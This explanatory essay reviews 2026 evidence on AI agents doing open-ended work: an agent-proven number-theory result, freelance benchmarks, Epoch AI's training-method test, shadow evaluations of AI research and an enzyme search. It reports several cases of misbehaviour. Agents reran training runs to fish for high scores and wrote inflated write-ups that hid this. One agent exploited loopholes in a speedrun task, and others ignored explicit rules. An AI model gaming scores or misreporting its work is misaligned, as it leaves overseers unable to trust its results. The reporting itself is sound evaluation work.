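Mathematicians had settled the same question for 3x = 0 in 1971, but for 5x = 0 they couldn't even show that the average was finite. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agents found a way to make the problem for 5x = 0 look like the one for 3x = 0. The condition 3x = 0 has three terms, x + x + x. The agents introduced a second element y and replaced 5x = 0 with two conditions, 2x = y and 2y = −x. Together these give 4x = −x, and so 5x = 0, but each has only three terms. Counting the solutions was still hard, and the agents used the theory of flows on spaces of lattices to show that the errors in the count cancel out. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents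 Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that this theory rarely appears in this area.

The harness, Cogentic, runs an unreleased version of Gemini 4. In each round a controller splits the problem into several directions, and separate agents try to prove something in each. The controller may not guess the answer or favour an approach. Some reviewing agents then check every draft, and others look for mistakes the drafts share. Reviewers must assume that each step is wrong and each citation is invented until they can establish otherwise. When they reject a draft, Cogentic records dead ends and any intermediate results that pass a second check in a persistent ledger. An agent's guess therefore can't reach the others as an established fact, which was the hardest failure to catch in ordinary shared notes. At the end, Cogentic wrote the main theorems and their proofs in Lean, a language that lets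 a computer check every step.

The only human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at DeepMind and Concordia University. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes the discovery as the system's work under his guidance. The agents first proved that the average is finite, and the research team then pushed them to find its exact value. Pagano worked out the central idea only by reading the finished proof. He then turned it into a general method for every odd prime with help from Aletheia2, a successor to the agent that Feng, Trinh and colleagues presented in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026). He gave the method to the agents, which used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem, a better bound for 7 and the main result of a second paper.

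Agents can work without such a guide when they are given a precise problem. A week earlier, Google had published six papers that Cogentic wrote from exact problem statements with no mathematician involved, as 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*. One gives a faster method, in theory, for factoring large numbers without relying on unproved assumptions. Pagano's most distinctive contribution, by contrast, was to see that a trick for one number was worth turning into a general method, a judgment that a proof checker could not have made.

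### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that no program can grade. Mazeika and colleagues built it in 2025 from projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent gets the client's brief and files. People compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score is the share of projects that pass. The agent doesn't learn the verdict while it works, so it has to judge for itself when a drawing or an animation is good enough.

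The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the model passed 41.3%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each passed about 21%. A client would still reject most of Fable 5.2's work, but the sixteenfold rise in 13 months is strong evidence that agents can improve quickly at jobs that have no automatic check.

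However, these projects are only partly open-ended. The client has already decided what to ask for, so a freelancer who designs packaging doesn't have to work out whether the company should sell the product. The evaluators also have a finished example to compare the work with.

### Inventing a training method

Researchers have to make more of those decisions themselves. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents could invent a language-model training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose it because the two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had finished training without seeing the SDPO paper. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. It had to develop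 a method that beat a strong existing one, doing all the work from the first idea to the final analysis.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, and when Epoch AI accounted for the slowdown and excluded gains that fell outside the rules, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

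Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average, which looks like a small improvement. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups also described the agents' methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or already existed.

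The agents had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Both fell short of the original method.

Results were much better on a narrower task. *CIFAR-10* is a standard set of small images, and programmers compete to train a network to recognise 94% of them correctly in the shortest time on one graphics card. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat the best known solutions, though it exploited loopholes in the task. Epoch AI's task also had a numerical score, but its training runs were slow and noisy, and an agent couldn't tell from the score which of its ideas were worth developing.

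Agents get even less guidance when they have to choose how to measure success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a November 2026 test of 25 machine-learning problems in which agents had 12 hours to design their own experiments and metrics. All five models fell below the target.

### Research that its own authors graded

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, web access and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model calls. The people who wrote the papers then reviewed the results.

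The agents did all the engineering without help, but made little progress on the questions. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. R&D World quotes one reviewer, David Africa, calling the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". A second model in a different harness failed in the same ways.

The researchers spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. Their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, describes agents that had good ideas but dropped them too soon. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the reviewers, but the agents rejected them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half their budget for model calls unused. They also ignored explicit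 rules about the length of the paper and how long to spend exploring.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting rapid self-improvement by AI. A reader pointed out that budgeting time and deciding when to seek criticism depend on the harness as well as the model. The second harness makes that explanation less likely, but both could share a weakness.

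If agents can do the engineering but not choose the direction, research will speed up much less than engineering does. Kirgis and colleagues refer to Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same speed, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. For example, making half of a project a hundred times as fast only about doubles its overall speed.

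### The enzyme search

One reported discovery seems to be an exception to these failures. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. A discovery like this can't be stated exactly in advance, as a theorem can, so the agents had to notice that something in the data was interesting.

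How much the agents did on their own is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than the company suggested. According to The New York Times, Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read them.

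Even if Anthropic is right about the conversations, its biologists could have steered the agents by choosing which databases to search or which odd results to pursue. A complete record of their instructions would show whether they did. Epoch AI avoided the problem in its main test by choosing a paper the models couldn't have seen and keeping people out of the run. The enzyme search also stopped before the slowest check, the laboratory experiments needed to find out what the system does, which was still unknown in early October.

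### Missing judgement or missing feedback

Agents may do worse on open-ended work because they lack judgement that no memory can supply. The best support for this explanation comes from the shadow evaluations, where the agents' own AI reviews covered many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents added caveats to their findings but continued in the same direction.

Clear feedback isn't always enough for agents to improve. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that models struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. Epoch AI told the agents to use the earlier games in each run for learning and scored only the last two. Kosmos had all the data in its shared record, but it was least accurate when interpreting its results.

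The other explanation is that agents lack good feedback, and that better harnesses and training will supply it. An AI review is a poor substitute for an expert's. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that its AI reviewer can't be trusted on its own, and an agent that often receives bad criticism has some reason to discount it. Developers have also had far more practice at rewarding correct proofs and working code than at rewarding good research questions. The rise in Remote Labor Index scores favours this view, since an inability to judge unmarked work should have held them down. Some of Kirgis and colleagues think their own agents lacked creativity, while others think the agents had fixed on an approach and couldn't use feedback.

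AI companies report that agents already make many research decisions. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model from a fairly vague prompt, and quotes Anthropic's June estimate that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. But that percentage counts every decision equally, and a single decision can matter a lot. Pagano's choice to generalise one trick, for example, led to a second paper. The newsletter Import AI predicts huge further gains in engineering but describes the evidence that AI can contribute field-changing insights as thin.

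On present evidence, missing feedback explains more of the gap in freelance work than in research. In research, the Epoch AI agents had a score and the shadow-evaluation agents had relevant criticism, but both used this feedback badly. Training might still improve how well agents use it.

A longer series of shadow evaluations could distinguish between the explanations. Suppose an agent attempts 50 unpublished questions, and the original authors review each attempt in detail. One copy of the agent keeps notes on the reviews, a second starts every question with an empty memory, and the developer trains the weights of a third on the same reviews. All three then attempt new questions in other fields, without reviews. The change of field matters because an agent could otherwise succeed by learning what particular reviewers like.

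If the copy with notes wrote much better papers than the copy without them, that would mean the agents had lacked feedback and that a memory could store what they learned from it. If only the retrained copy improved, feedback would be enough, but notes couldn't store the judgement it taught, as Patel argues. If none of them improved, the first explanation would look much stronger. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with new models. Better scores would show that the gap was closing but not why, because a new model comes with new training and often a new harness.
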